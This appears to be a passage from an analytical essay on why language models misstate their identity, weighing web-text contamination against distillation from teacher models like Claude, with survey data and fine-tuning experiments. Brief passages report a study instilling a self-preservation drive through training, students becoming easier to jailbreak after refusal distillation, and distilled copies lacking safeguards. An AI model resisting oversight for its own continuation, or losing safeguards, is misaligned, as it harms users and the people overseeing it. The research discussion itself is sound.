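The web view has better evidence from a company that hardly anyone suspects of copying Chinese models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Within hours, according to Gjorgjievski's *Did Claude Opus 4.8 distill Alibaba's Qwen* (2026), people were asking it in Chinese what model it was, and it sometimes answered Tongyi Qianwen, the Chinese name of Alibaba's Qwen. A Chinese commentator posted a screenshot and said that Anthropic had distilled Qwen. Other users got DeepSeek's name instead, as ITHome's *又双标？Anthropic指责阿里巴巴蒸馏其AI* (2026) also reports. *Some models don’t identify with their official name* tested an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in Chinese in March 2026, and it answered ChatGPT to one prompt and DeepSeek to another.

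Gjorgjievski thinks the most likely cause is Chinese web text. Alibaba releases many of its Qwen models under a permissive licence, so their outputs, documentation and self-introductions are widespread on the Chinese internet. A model trained on many examples of "I am Tongyi Qianwen" after a short Chinese question may continue the pattern.

Some of the screenshots may come from users who weren't talking to Claude, but that doesn't explain the behaviour itself. Resellers offer access to Claude in China, and a dishonest one could pass requests to a cheaper model such as Qwen. One user said they had suspected this until they got the same answer through Anthropic's official interface. *Who do LLMs self identify as* checked more systematically and found that Opus 4.8 gave wrong names at about the same rate through Anthropic directly, the reseller OpenRouter and Amazon's cloud service. Nobody has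 explained why the rate was significantly higher through Google's cloud service.

ZenMux's *Data Explorer* has the most detailed figures. ZenMux, which sells access to many companies' models, asked 48 of these models about their identity in ten languages and collected 50,700 answers. The table shows how often Opus 4.8 correctly named Anthropic as its developer.

| Language of the question | Correct answers from Claude Opus 4.8 |
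|---|---|
| English | 100% |
| Chinese, traditional characters | 99.1% |
| Portuguese | 95.5% |
| Spanish | 93.6% |
| Chinese, simplified characters | 67.3% |

The 32-point gap between simplified and traditional Chinese is the most informative result. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China, and traditional ones in Taiwan and Hong Kong. If Opus 4.8 were simply bad at answering such questions in Chinese, both scores should be low. The persona account explains why the errors are concentrated in simplified Chinese, because Qwen and DeepSeek are mainland products whose text is mostly in that script. Judging by the percentages, there were about 110 answers for each script, so the gap is far too large to be chance.

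The wrong name varies, though. When Opus 4.8 gave a wrong name in ZenMux's tests, it was nearly always DeepSeek and never Qwen, the name that caused the fuss in May. Gjorgjievski treats this inconsistency as a sign of contaminated web text, and argues that a model distilled from Qwen would probably make the same mistake every time. That standard is too strict, because Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V3 also sometimes gave their own names, so neither would count as distilled. It makes more sense to check only whether the wrong answers agree with one another.

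The context may also lead a model to adopt more than a name. *Who do LLMs self identify as* includes replies in which one Claude model introduced itself in Chinese as Alibaba's Qwen, and another said in Russian that it was DeepSeek-V3. Both offered to help and added a smiling emoji, which would be consistent with borrowing a character as well as a name. But two replies are weak evidence, especially as Claude sometimes uses emojis under its own name.

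If a wrong name alone proves copying, then Anthropic trained Claude on answers from both Qwen and DeepSeek. Outsiders don't know whether Anthropic used any of Qwen's outputs, as Gjorgjievski says. But anyone who finds such training implausible has to accept that web text can produce a wrong name in a leading model, and then needs another reason to think Kimi's wrong name came from somewhere else. Developers can also eliminate wrong names. All three Claude 5.5 models that ZenMux tested named themselves correctly in every answer.

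### Do models know how other models write?

The persona account can explain more than wrong names only if models have learned how other assistants write and think. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*. They showed a model a single answer from another model and asked which family had produced it, with GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama, Mistral and "can't tell" as the options. The answers included maths solutions, code, summaries, and opinions on politics and morals.

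Judging models correctly identified the model that wrote a text 33.8 percent of the time when that model came out before the judge's training data ended, and 14.9 percent of the time when it came out later. Random guessing among the six options would be right 16.7 percent of the time, so the judges did no better than chance on models too new to be in their training data. This supports the view that models learn other assistants' styles from their training text. It isn't conclusive, because the older models also tend to have more famous names, and a judge that often guesses "GPT" will do well whenever GPT is the author.

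Choi and colleagues also report that models are best at recognising their own family, but their scores don't show much recognition. They used the F1 score, which combines how many of a family's answers the judge finds with how often it is right when it names that family. Two of the nine authors came from each family except Mistral, which had one. If every author supplied the same number of answers, a judge that always gave its own family's name would be right 2/9 of the time and would miss none of its own family's answers. Its score would be:

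> F1 = 2 × (2/9 × 1) / (2/9 + 1) = 4/11 ≈ 0.36

On maths, news summaries and politics, the GPT, Claude and Llama families scored between 0.33 and 0.37 on their own answers, as one would expect if the judges mostly named themselves whatever they read. But the DeepSeek models scored only 0.13 to 0.18 on their own family and 0.23 to 0.33 on GPT. They seem to have been more inclined to name GPT than DeepSeek as the author of a text, as V3 was when answering questions about itself.

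Recognising a style is easier than writing in it. A reader can tell Hemingway from Austen without being able to write like either. The experiment makes it plausible that a model has learned something about how ChatGPT writes, but it can't show that the model will behave like ChatGPT when it calls itself ChatGPT.

### Scattered names and repeated names

If the web supplies the names, a model that has not reliably learned its identity should give a variety of them, with the famous ones most common. Some models do this. LongCat-2.5-preview, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, named its own maker in 9.8 percent of ZenMux's tests. It named Anthropic in 41.2 percent, OpenAI in 11.8 percent and Google in 9.8 percent, and occasionally gave about forty other names, including Ford, Zoom and Starlink. Distillation is not a plausible source for a name like Ford. Tencent's hy3-preview gave a similar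 spread, and its accuracy depended heavily on language, from 98.2 percent in simplified Chinese to 0.9 percent in French.

Web text is a weaker explanation for other models that repeat a single wrong name. *Who do LLMs self identify as* found that 95 to 100 percent of the wrong names from three Kimi models, K2, K2-0905 and K2.5, were Claude. If web text were the cause, ChatGPT should have appeared at least as often, unless the models' training text happened to contain far more about Claude.

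DeepSeek's recent models are harder still to explain by web text alone. In ZenMux's tests, V4.1 Flash's answers named OpenAI as its maker 77.1 percent of the time and Anthropic 0.3 percent, while those of V4 Flash, the earlier version of the same small model, were right 96.6 percent of the time. V4 Pro made far fewer mistakes than V4.1 Flash, but its answers named Anthropic 7.3 percent of the time and OpenAI only 0.5 percent. The web doesn't change enough between neighbouring versions to turn a rare error into the usual answer, or to make one company's models name different rivals. DeepSeek must have trained the models differently. Post-training is the obvious candidate, though the pretraining data may also have changed.

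The two explanations can also work together. *Who do LLMs self identify as* suggests that a model might infer that it is Claude from training data that resembles Claude's answers. The model would have learned what Claude is like from web text, and the post-training data would make it more likely to adopt that character, even if the developer had deleted the word "Claude" from every example. This would explain why a wrong name can survive a find-and-replace. The name would then be an indirect sign of distillation, because it would come from the web and the collected answers would only determine which character from the web the model adopted.

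ByteDance, which makes the Doubao models, could in principle serve as a comparison. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. When Stan wrote this in August 2026, Anthropic had not accused ByteDance of copying Claude. Yet ZenMux found that ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Code named OpenAI as its maker in 28.7 percent of answers and Anthropic in 10.2 percent. If ByteDance's researchers obeyed the ban, web text or public datasets can produce wrong names at a high rate.

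But the three other Doubao models in the test were right at least 99.5 percent of the time, and they presumably learned from much the same web. ByteDance may have spent less effort teaching a coding model its name, or it may have used other companies' answers for coding despite the ban. In June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of running the largest known campaign to collect Claude's answers, but Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, the only Qwen model that ZenMux tested, never gave a wrong name.

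## The view that students copy style and little else

People who hold the third view can accept that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers and still doubt that Kimi became much like Claude. They think imitation teaches a student its teacher's style but leaves its knowledge, abilities and values mostly as they were after pretraining. This is plausible because pretraining uses far more data than imitation does. A model that has read trillions of tokens of web text can learn from a few million more to open an answer with an overview and close with a summary, but those extra tokens contain only a tiny share of what its teacher knows. A name is about as easy to learn as an opening phrase, so a student calling itself by its teacher's name would be poor evidence that it had also acquired its teacher's knowledge, abilities or values.

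### The imitation models of 2023

The best-known evidence for this view comes from *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, May 2023), which tested whether open assistants such as Alpaca and Vicuna were catching up with ChatGPT, as they seemed to be. The researchers fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's conversations, mostly from ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70 percent of the students' answers as equal or better.

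Benchmarks gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 17 before imitation training and 10 after. The 13-billion version fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students didn't improve on tests of general knowledge or programming either. More imitation data didn't help, but starting from a larger base model did.

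The crowd workers missed this because the students had learned to write like ChatGPT. The table compares LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's at different amounts of imitation data. ChatGPT's own answers vary, so the last column shows how well a second ChatGPT answer matches the first, which is roughly the closest match a student could achieve.

| Measure | No imitation data | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
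|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

In one example, a student explained how one machine learning algorithm improves on another. Its answer had the same overview, list and closing summary as ChatGPT's, but it was completely wrong.

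The falling scores may exaggerate how much knowledge the students lost. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the expected wording, so a student trained to reply in full paragraphs may be marked wrong even when its reply contains the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues suspected a similar tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

They also raised the scores by having ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions and training students only on those. The smaller LLaMA model's score rose to 22 and the larger's to 27, closing 36 and 64 percent of the gap to ChatGPT. Some of this gain may again be due to format, but clearly a lot depends on whether the training data cover the task.

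With more imitation data, the students also picked up ChatGPT's caution, writing less toxic text and declining requests much as it did. Gudibande and colleagues counted this as part of the teacher's style, which is a very broad use of the word. If refusals are style, then students that copy only style can still copy a good deal of the teacher's behaviour.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

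In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed a more general form of the idea in *LIMA*, which they called the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It states that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (turning the model into an assistant) only teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment.

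LIMA is a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on exactly 1,000 examples. Three quarters of these came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People judged LIMA's answers to 300 test requests at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

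LIMA wasn't trained on another model's answers, so it supports the third view only indirectly, by suggesting that post-training adds little knowledge. LIMA's main evidence is people's preferences, which Gudibande and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what a model knows, since people can prefer a tidy answer that is wrong.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* replaces the vague terms with a measurement. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it, and then asks how much shorter the program gets if it can use a trained model:

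> information a model contains about a task = length of the shortest program without the model − length of the shortest program with it

The hypothesis is then that, for many hard tasks, the program is short once it can use a pretrained model. The researchers found programs as small as 151 kilobytes that got strong results on some tasks. But getting the best performance from a model with only pretraining could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training cut this by several orders of magnitude. So post-training has a large effect, even if it mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach.

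There is also some evidence that post-training changes more than format. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined a change in how models judge a text and traced it to weights in their early layers, where post-training had altered how the models use the text when processing the question.

### What reasoning distillation changed

The claim that ability doesn't pass from teacher to student became much harder to defend in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It did not train these smaller models with *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9 percent of the problems from AIME 2024, an American school mathematics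 competition. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far more capable model in most respects, solved 9.3 percent.

Much smaller datasets worked too. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 questions, each paired with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The table compares four models built on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions.

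| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's own assistant version | 26.7% | 49.0% |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |

Newer models score much higher, but the comparison still shows how much a student can gain from a teacher's text alone. R1's student beat the model that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error for over 10,000 steps.

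The gains were uneven, however. R1's student scored 46 points higher than Alibaba's version on AIME but only 13 points higher on GPQA, which requires much more specialist knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter student that beat GPT-4o at competition maths scored 33.8 percent on GPQA, against GPT-4o's 49.9. These results fit a weaker form of the third view, in which students learn how to work through a problem more readily than they learn facts.

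### New abilities or old ones

Someone who holds the third view can reply that the students already had these abilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes already accessible behaviour more likely from training that expands what a model can do. It argues that fine-tuning on good demonstrations can do either.

Training in the Gemini experiment seems to have drawn out abilities the student already had. Only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 answers were correct, and training on the full pool of 59,000 brought no substantial further gain. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) also found that training on incorrect solutions did little harm, while the structure of the reasoning was critical. A student can hardly learn new mathematics from wrong solutions, but it can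 learn to check its work and go back when a step fails.

Style and ability are hard to separate in a reasoning model because it works through problems in writing. A habit of writing "wait" and checking the last step can change which problems it solves. Muennighoff and colleagues raised their student's AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent partly by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop too early.

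On hard problems, though, training on a small dataset works much less well than training on a large one, which suggests that distillation does more than draw out abilities the model already has. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 23 percent on AIME after training on the 1,000 examples, while the model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 59 percent.

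A more direct test is to give the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability *p* each time, then:

> probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem only 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training only makes rare successes common, the original model should catch up with the trained one as the number of attempts grows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found that the original model did not catch up with one of R1's students, and concluded that the student had learned new ways of reasoning.

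Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, disagreed about the cause. They trained a student on a teacher's correct solutions, using only problems that the original model had already solved at least once in 256 attempts. This was meant to pass on the teacher's way of reasoning without new knowledge. The student's accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 60 to 68 percent, but when the models had many attempts at each problem, the original overtook the student. R1's student kept its lead, with 70.0 percent against 56.7 on AIME 2025 after 256 attempts. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation extends what a model can do only when it brings new knowledge.

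This is weaker evidence than it looks. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the lead was 21 problems to 17. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guessed at random 256 times would have about a 23 percent chance of getting a problem right at least once. The students also differed in more than knowledge, since R1's student trained on 800,000 examples and the other on at most 30,000.

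Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, looked at individual sentences instead. They gave distilled models new problems, then calculated how likely the teacher and the original student were to write each sentence of the answers. The teacher was much more likely than the original student to write some sentences. The two were about equally likely to write others, and distillation had made the student more likely to write them. Together these two kinds usually made up over 70 percent of the text. Sentences typical of the teacher were most common near the start, where the model analyses the question and plans its answer. So distillation seems both to add the teacher's patterns and to strengthen some the student already had.

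*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) separates skill from knowledge most cleanly. The facts were tables of random digits, which a model can only memorise, and the skill was combining results from separate branches of a calculation. The student wrote its own answers and learned from the probabilities its teacher gave to each possible token. On calculations with a new structure, students of a skilled teacher scored 79.1 percent, while students whose teacher lacked the skill scored 0.7 percent. When the teacher knew extra facts, its students recalled only 13.1 percent of them.

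But this failure to pass on facts depended on the training objective. The main experiments used a loss that weights each token by the student's own probability, so the right answer to an unfamiliar question has little effect. When Tang and Yang weighted tokens by the teacher's probabilities instead, the student learned much more factual knowledge. Ordinary training on a teacher's text resembles this teacher-weighted version, because the teacher's most likely tokens appear most often in the data. So although the experiment is good evidence that skills can transfer, it gives little reason to think that a model trained on Claude's answers would fail to learn facts.

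The effect of distillation also depends on the stage of training. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) found that moderate distillation during pretraining tended to improve both reasoning and recall. Once pretraining was well advanced, stronger distillation improved reasoning but weakened recall, though later post-training reduced or reversed the drop in recall when the teacher was larger.

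These results refute the strong claim that students copy only style. Sceptics now tend to dispute how much distillation matters. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, calls a frontier model's answers a fantastic way to get a student started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main reason for Chinese companies' progress.

### Abilities without safeguards

Anthropic also thinks that a student can copy some traits without others. In its February announcement, it argued that illicit copies gain Claude's abilities but are unlikely to keep its safeguards. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief published the same day by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, raised the same concern. Gudibande and colleagues found nearly the reverse, as their students picked up ChatGPT's refusals without its abilities.

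The two findings can both be right, because the data were different. ShareGPT contained many kinds of conversations, while the companies that Anthropic accused collected mainly technical work and could discard any refusals. A developer can also use a teacher model to give a student opinions that the developer has chosen. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics.

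If Kimi can acquire Claude's programming skill without its safeguards, as Anthropic argues, it can presumably also acquire Claude's name without its opinions. Anthropic's argument therefore weakens the case for treating a wrong name as evidence that a model has copied another model's other traits.

### What the view predicts

On the third view, students should easily pick up a teacher's name and phrasing, but much less of its opinions and refusals. Suppose a researcher trains two different base models on ordinary answers from each of two teachers. Students of the same teacher should sound alike and may give the same wrong name. Their opinions and the requests they refuse should depend more on their base model than on their teacher.

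The prediction about refusals is the weakest, because Gudibande's students picked up their teacher's refusals. But *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* reports that after training on a teacher's refusals, students were tricked into harmful answers more often, by up to 16.6 percentage points.

A student model can pick up values from data designed to convey them. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained a small Qwen model on answers meant to instil concern for animal welfare or a drive for self-preservation. Answers rewritten by GPT-4.1 instilled the trait more strongly than answers rewritten by the student itself, and lowered its GPQA score more. The student took on the trait and lost ability, the opposite of what the third view would suggest. A harder test for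 the view is whether students also pick up opinions from ordinary answers about code or cooking that were not designed to convey them.

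## What a wrong name shows about a model's training

Most models give a wrong name now and then, so a single screenshot is poor evidence of how a developer trained its model. A wrong name is stronger evidence if the model gives it repeatedly and similar models don't.

### How common wrong names are

In March 2026, a researcher tested 102 models with 32 prompts in English and Chinese, ranging from "What is your name?" to a plain "hi". With repeats, each model received 56 requests. Probably 38 of the models claimed at least once to be another company's. The researcher gave that figure in the results but 36 in the introduction, and only 38 adds up to 102 with the 64 models that the results count as always using their official names.

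A few models often gave a wrong name. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so in 77 percent of its replies, Kimi K2.5 in 39 percent and DeepSeek V3 in 16 percent. Lucas Beyer got a much higher rate from V3 in December 2024, five replies in eight, so the rate probably depends a good deal on the wording of the question or the exact version of the model. The March figures may also be slightly too high, because the researcher searched both the replies and the models' written reasoning for rivals' names, and a model can mention ChatGPT in its reasoning without claiming to be it.

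Hidden system prompts are a bigger problem for such tests. A system prompt is text that a developer or reseller places before the user's first message, usually where the user can't see it. If it gives the model a name, the model may repeat that name. A hidden prompt can therefore cover up a wrong name that the model learned in training, or supply one that it never learned.

The researcher looked for hidden prompts by checking token counts. A message like "hi" should be about ten tokens at most, including the formatting around it, so a much higher count means someone has added text. The March survey left out 25 models for this reason, including Grok 4 and several models from MiniMax and ByteDance. The results therefore describe models without hidden prompts, which may behave differently from the products customers use.

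A larger survey, the one that found Kimi's wrong names to be nearly always Claude, followed in August 2026. Of 238 models on the reseller OpenRouter, the researcher found a service without hidden prompts for 180, and tested those along with ten open models run separately. Each model answered eight short questions in eight languages, five times each, which gave 320 replies per model. About 60 percent of the 190 models gave a wrong name at least once. But only about 8 percent of all replies contained one, and the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1 percent of its replies, or three at most.

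The share of models that gave a wrong name at least once was 37 percent in March and 60 percent in August. This doesn't show that the problem grew, because the August survey was longer and a longer test is more likely to catch a rare error. A model that gives a wrong name in 1 percent of its replies has a 43 percent chance of doing so at least once in 56 replies, and a 96 percent chance in 320. The August survey also covered six more languages, and models made the fewest mistakes in English.

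ZenMux found wrong names in 8.2 percent of answers, almost the same overall rate as in the August survey. Three of its 48 models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LongCat-2.5-preview and hy3-preview) produced about 55 percent of the wrong names, while 16 models gave the right name every time. An occasional wrong name is therefore normal, but a high rate is unusual and needs an explanation.

Models from the companies that others supposedly copy also occasionally give the wrong name or developer. In the August survey, an OpenAI model replied in Chinese that Anthropic had developed it, and a Google model replied in English that the user could call it ChatGPT.

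### An early attempt to find the cause

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, asked 27 models up to 77 questions each and found that seven (26 percent) were confused about their identity. Spark, an assistant from the Chinese company iFlytek, was one of the cases that prompted the study. It had appeared to acknowledge that OpenAI developed it, and had sent a user to OpenAI's website for programmers. iFlytek said its training data overlapped with other companies' because they all used common public datasets. By the time of the study, Spark answered every identity question with its own name.

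To test whether the confused models were copies, Li and colleagues compared models' answers to the same requests, using measures such as how often each part of speech appeared. Different versions of one model wrote alike, but the confused models wrote quite differently from one another. The researchers concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations, made up by the models, rather than signs that one company had reused another's model.

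This is good evidence against the suspicion that a company was selling ChatGPT under a new name. It is much weaker evidence against distillation, because a student model can learn from some of a teacher's answers and still write differently overall.

### Consistent and scattered names

In the August survey, Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 percent of its replies. Like LongCat's, its wrong names varied widely. It used more than a dozen, and the most common accounted for less than half of the errors, so nobody could infer a teacher from them.

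A consistent name, like the Kimi models' "Claude", is more informative, but it can also come from the web. The assistant versions of Olmo consistently called themselves ChatGPT, which is the name a model would most likely learn from English web text. Similarly, a model that calls itself DeepSeek in Chinese may have learned the name from Chinese web text. Language can also affect whether a model gives its own name correctly. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models often gave wrong names in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, perhaps because Alibaba had taught them their name mainly in Chinese.

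The wrong name a model gives also depends on how the question is asked. The researcher who ran the August survey also asked models "Are you X?", using the names of ten real assistants and three invented ones. The invented names tested how readily a model would agree to any name. Models said yes to Qwen most often, followed by Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, and almost never to Mistral or Llama. When they had to supply a name themselves, the wrong names were mostly ChatGPT and Claude. A screenshot of a model agreeing that it is Qwen is therefore weaker evidence than a reply in which the model supplied the name itself.

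### A thousand answers with the names removed

Surveys can't show why a model gives a wrong name, because outsiders rarely know what it was trained on. In July 2026, researchers ran an experiment that could. They had several teacher models answer 1,000 everyday requests from No Robots, a public dataset. They left out the dataset's role-playing conversations and used a keyword filter to remove examples that mentioned a model, its developer or AI in general. They then fine-tuned open models on one teacher's answers at a time.

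The researchers also used the dataset's human-written answers as a control. A student trained on these learned to answer the same requests without seeing any text from the teachers. The training was light in every case. It used LoRA, which changes only a small set of added weights, and one pass through the data took about 16 updates.

Afterwards, the researchers asked each student 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, and had GPT-4.1 mini classify the 176 replies. The table shows the results for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model.

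| Name the model gave | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After the named assistant's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% (teacher: GPT-4o) |
| Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% (teacher: Claude Sonnet 4) |

The student's fine-tuning data did not contain the word "Claude", but the student called itself Claude in more than half of its replies. After training on answers from the newer Claude Sonnet 5, it also did so in 54.0 percent of replies. When asked "who do you work for lol", the student named OpenAI in seven out of eight replies after training on GPT-4o's answers, and Anthropic in seven out of eight after training on Sonnet 4's.

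So a developer can't prevent wrong names just by deleting a rival's name from the data. The LessWrong commenter was partly right to doubt that plain copying could explain wrong names, because the student in this experiment had no name to copy.

The result also undermines the best argument for the fast-channel view, which was that a name should be hard to pass on because assistants rarely state it. If a name can appear without being in the data, its appearance doesn't show that more common habits were also passed on. It does suggest that the student picked up some of the teacher's manner, since the fine-tuning data could convey nothing else.

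In the control, training on human answers alone raised the share of replies naming GPT from 25.6 to 45.5 percent. This was partly because the student named an assistant of any kind more often, in 62.5 percent of replies instead of 50.0 percent. But GPT's share of those names also rose, from 51 to 73 percent. A developer could therefore fine-tune a model entirely on human writing and still get one that calls itself ChatGPT almost half the time. This makes DeepSeek V3's claims to be ChatGPT very weak evidence that DeepSeek had collected OpenAI's answers.

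### Where the students got the name

If the name wasn't in the fine-tuning data, the student must have learned it earlier. The researchers think that models learn in pretraining how each assistant writes and what it calls itself, so training a model on the style leads it to use the name. This is the persona account, in which the teacher's answers determine which persona the student adopts.

Tests on nine base models support this explanation. Every model except Pythia called itself GPT significantly more often after training on GPT-4o's answers than after training on human ones. Pythia's pretraining text predates ChatGPT, so the name could hardly have appeared in it. Claude's answers had a clear effect only on more recent models such as Olmo 3, and Gemini's only on Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, which are newer still. Within a family, larger models tended to change more than smaller ones.

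The trend is consistent with the web gradually filling with text from more assistants, but newer base models differ in other ways too. Their developers may have added model-written text to pretraining on purpose, as the Olmo team did in midtraining. The two Qwen3.5 base models often called themselves Qwen before any fine-tuning, which suggests Alibaba had included examples that teach the name. The trend therefore shows that pretraining matters, but not how much of the effect comes from ordinary web pages.

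The researchers also counted names in several sets of pretraining text. Olmo 3's contained 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT, nearly a thousand times as many as the 65,831 mentions of DeepSeek. The scarcity of DeepSeek mentions may be why answers from DeepSeek V3 hardly changed what Olmo called itself. Counts for Claude and Gemini are less reliable, since the words can also refer to a painter or a constellation. One document in an older set shows how a model could learn a name and a style together. A user asks Claude why anyone should take an interest in Claude, and Claude replies with a list of reasons in its usual style.

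The students usually got the version wrong and tended to name an older, better-known model from their teacher's family. One Qwen model trained on Claude Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and when it claimed to be Claude, it mentioned Claude 4 only about one time in ten. A wrong name can therefore suggest which family the teacher belongs to, but it is a poor guide to the particular model. If Kimi K3 calls itself Claude, for example, that doesn't help show whether Moonshot used Fable or an older model.

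### Style or content

To find out which part of the answers mattered, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in the broken English of a cartoon caveman, without headings or bold type. A list of territories by country, for example, began "Me talk place names by country." The rewriting kept much of the content but removed Claude's style. The researchers then trained three assistants on the rewritten answers, choosing the ones that the original answers had affected most.

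The effect almost disappeared in two of the three models. In the third, DeepSeek V3.1, the original answers had raised the share of Claude claims by 66 percentage points, and the caveman versions still raised it by 28. Style seems to be the main cause, but DeepSeek V3.1 must also have responded to something else, such as Claude's choice of what to include.

The test may exaggerate the role of style. No assistant normally writes like a caveman, so the rewritten answers may have made the students less likely to adopt any assistant's identity. A fairer comparison would rewrite Claude's answers in the style of another assistant, or human answers in the style of Claude. If style is what matters, students trained on the rewritten human answers should call themselves Claude, even though Claude supplied none of the content.

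### Assistants with a name of their own

Most people use a model only after post-training, by which point its developer has usually taught it a name. The researchers tested ten such models, and the results varied widely. NVIDIA's Nemotron models hardly changed, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS changed only in becoming more likely to call itself GPT. DeepSeek V3.1 and the largest Qwen3.5 model changed the most. In two comparisons of a base model with its finished assistant, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, the base model changed much more.

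Thorough training on the right name is a likely reason for this resistance. The researchers found strong shifts towards Claude and Gemini only in some Chinese assistants, but were unsure whether this was a sign that those models had learned from Claude or Gemini before. Developers of the other models may simply have taught them their names more thoroughly.

A model giving its correct name is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on another model's answers. The largest Qwen3.5 model called itself Claude in 0.6 percent of replies as released and in 4.0 percent after training on human answers. After one pass through 1,000 answers from Claude, it did so in 40.3 percent of replies, still less than half.

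The researchers then checked whether this student had picked up Claude's opinions along with its name. They asked it 20 questions on subjects that are politically sensitive in China, five times each, and sorted the answers by whether they asserted the Chinese government's position, criticised it, gave both sides or refused. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o almost never asserted the government's position, but every fine-tuned Qwen did so significantly more often. When asked about Taiwan, the student trained on Claude's answers called it an inalienable part of China all five times, while Claude described its status as "complex and contested".

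So a model can take on Claude's name without its views on China. But this was a hard test of whether views transfer, because the training data consisted of everyday requests, Alibaba had presumably trained the original model carefully on these subjects, and the student called itself Claude in fewer than half of its replies. Training on more of Claude's answers, or asking questions on which Alibaba had no particular position, might give a different result.

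The researchers also trained each student only once, so they don't know how much the results would vary with a different random order of examples. They used a standard learning rate without trying others. If all 176 replies were independent, the 95 percent interval for Olmo's 52.8 percent would be about 45 to 60 percent, but the true uncertainty is larger because the replies came from only 22 questions. These limits don't undermine the contrast between 2.8 and 52.8 percent, but small differences between students may be due to chance.

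### Ryan Greenblatt's tests of Kimi K3

The July experiment shows what can cause a wrong name, but not what caused Kimi's. Ryan Greenblatt's study of Kimi K3 has the advantage of comparison models. According to *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, he collected 48 replies each from a Qwen model and a GPT model, and neither claimed to be Claude. Second-hand accounts say K3 did so in seven of 48 replies, or about 15 percent.

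If that total is right, the 95 percent interval is about 7 to 27 percent for K3 and 0 to about 7 percent for each comparison model. The difference is unlikely to be luck, because if K3 and one of the comparison models had the same underlying rate, the chance that all seven claims would come from K3 would be only about 0.6 percent.

But most of K3's claims to be Claude came in response to one phrasing of the question. The overall percentage therefore depends on how often Greenblatt used that phrasing, and could have been much higher or lower with different questions. Other reports vary too. The identity-swap study that summarises his work got four Claude claims in ten on 17 July, while a user quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put the rate at one in ten.

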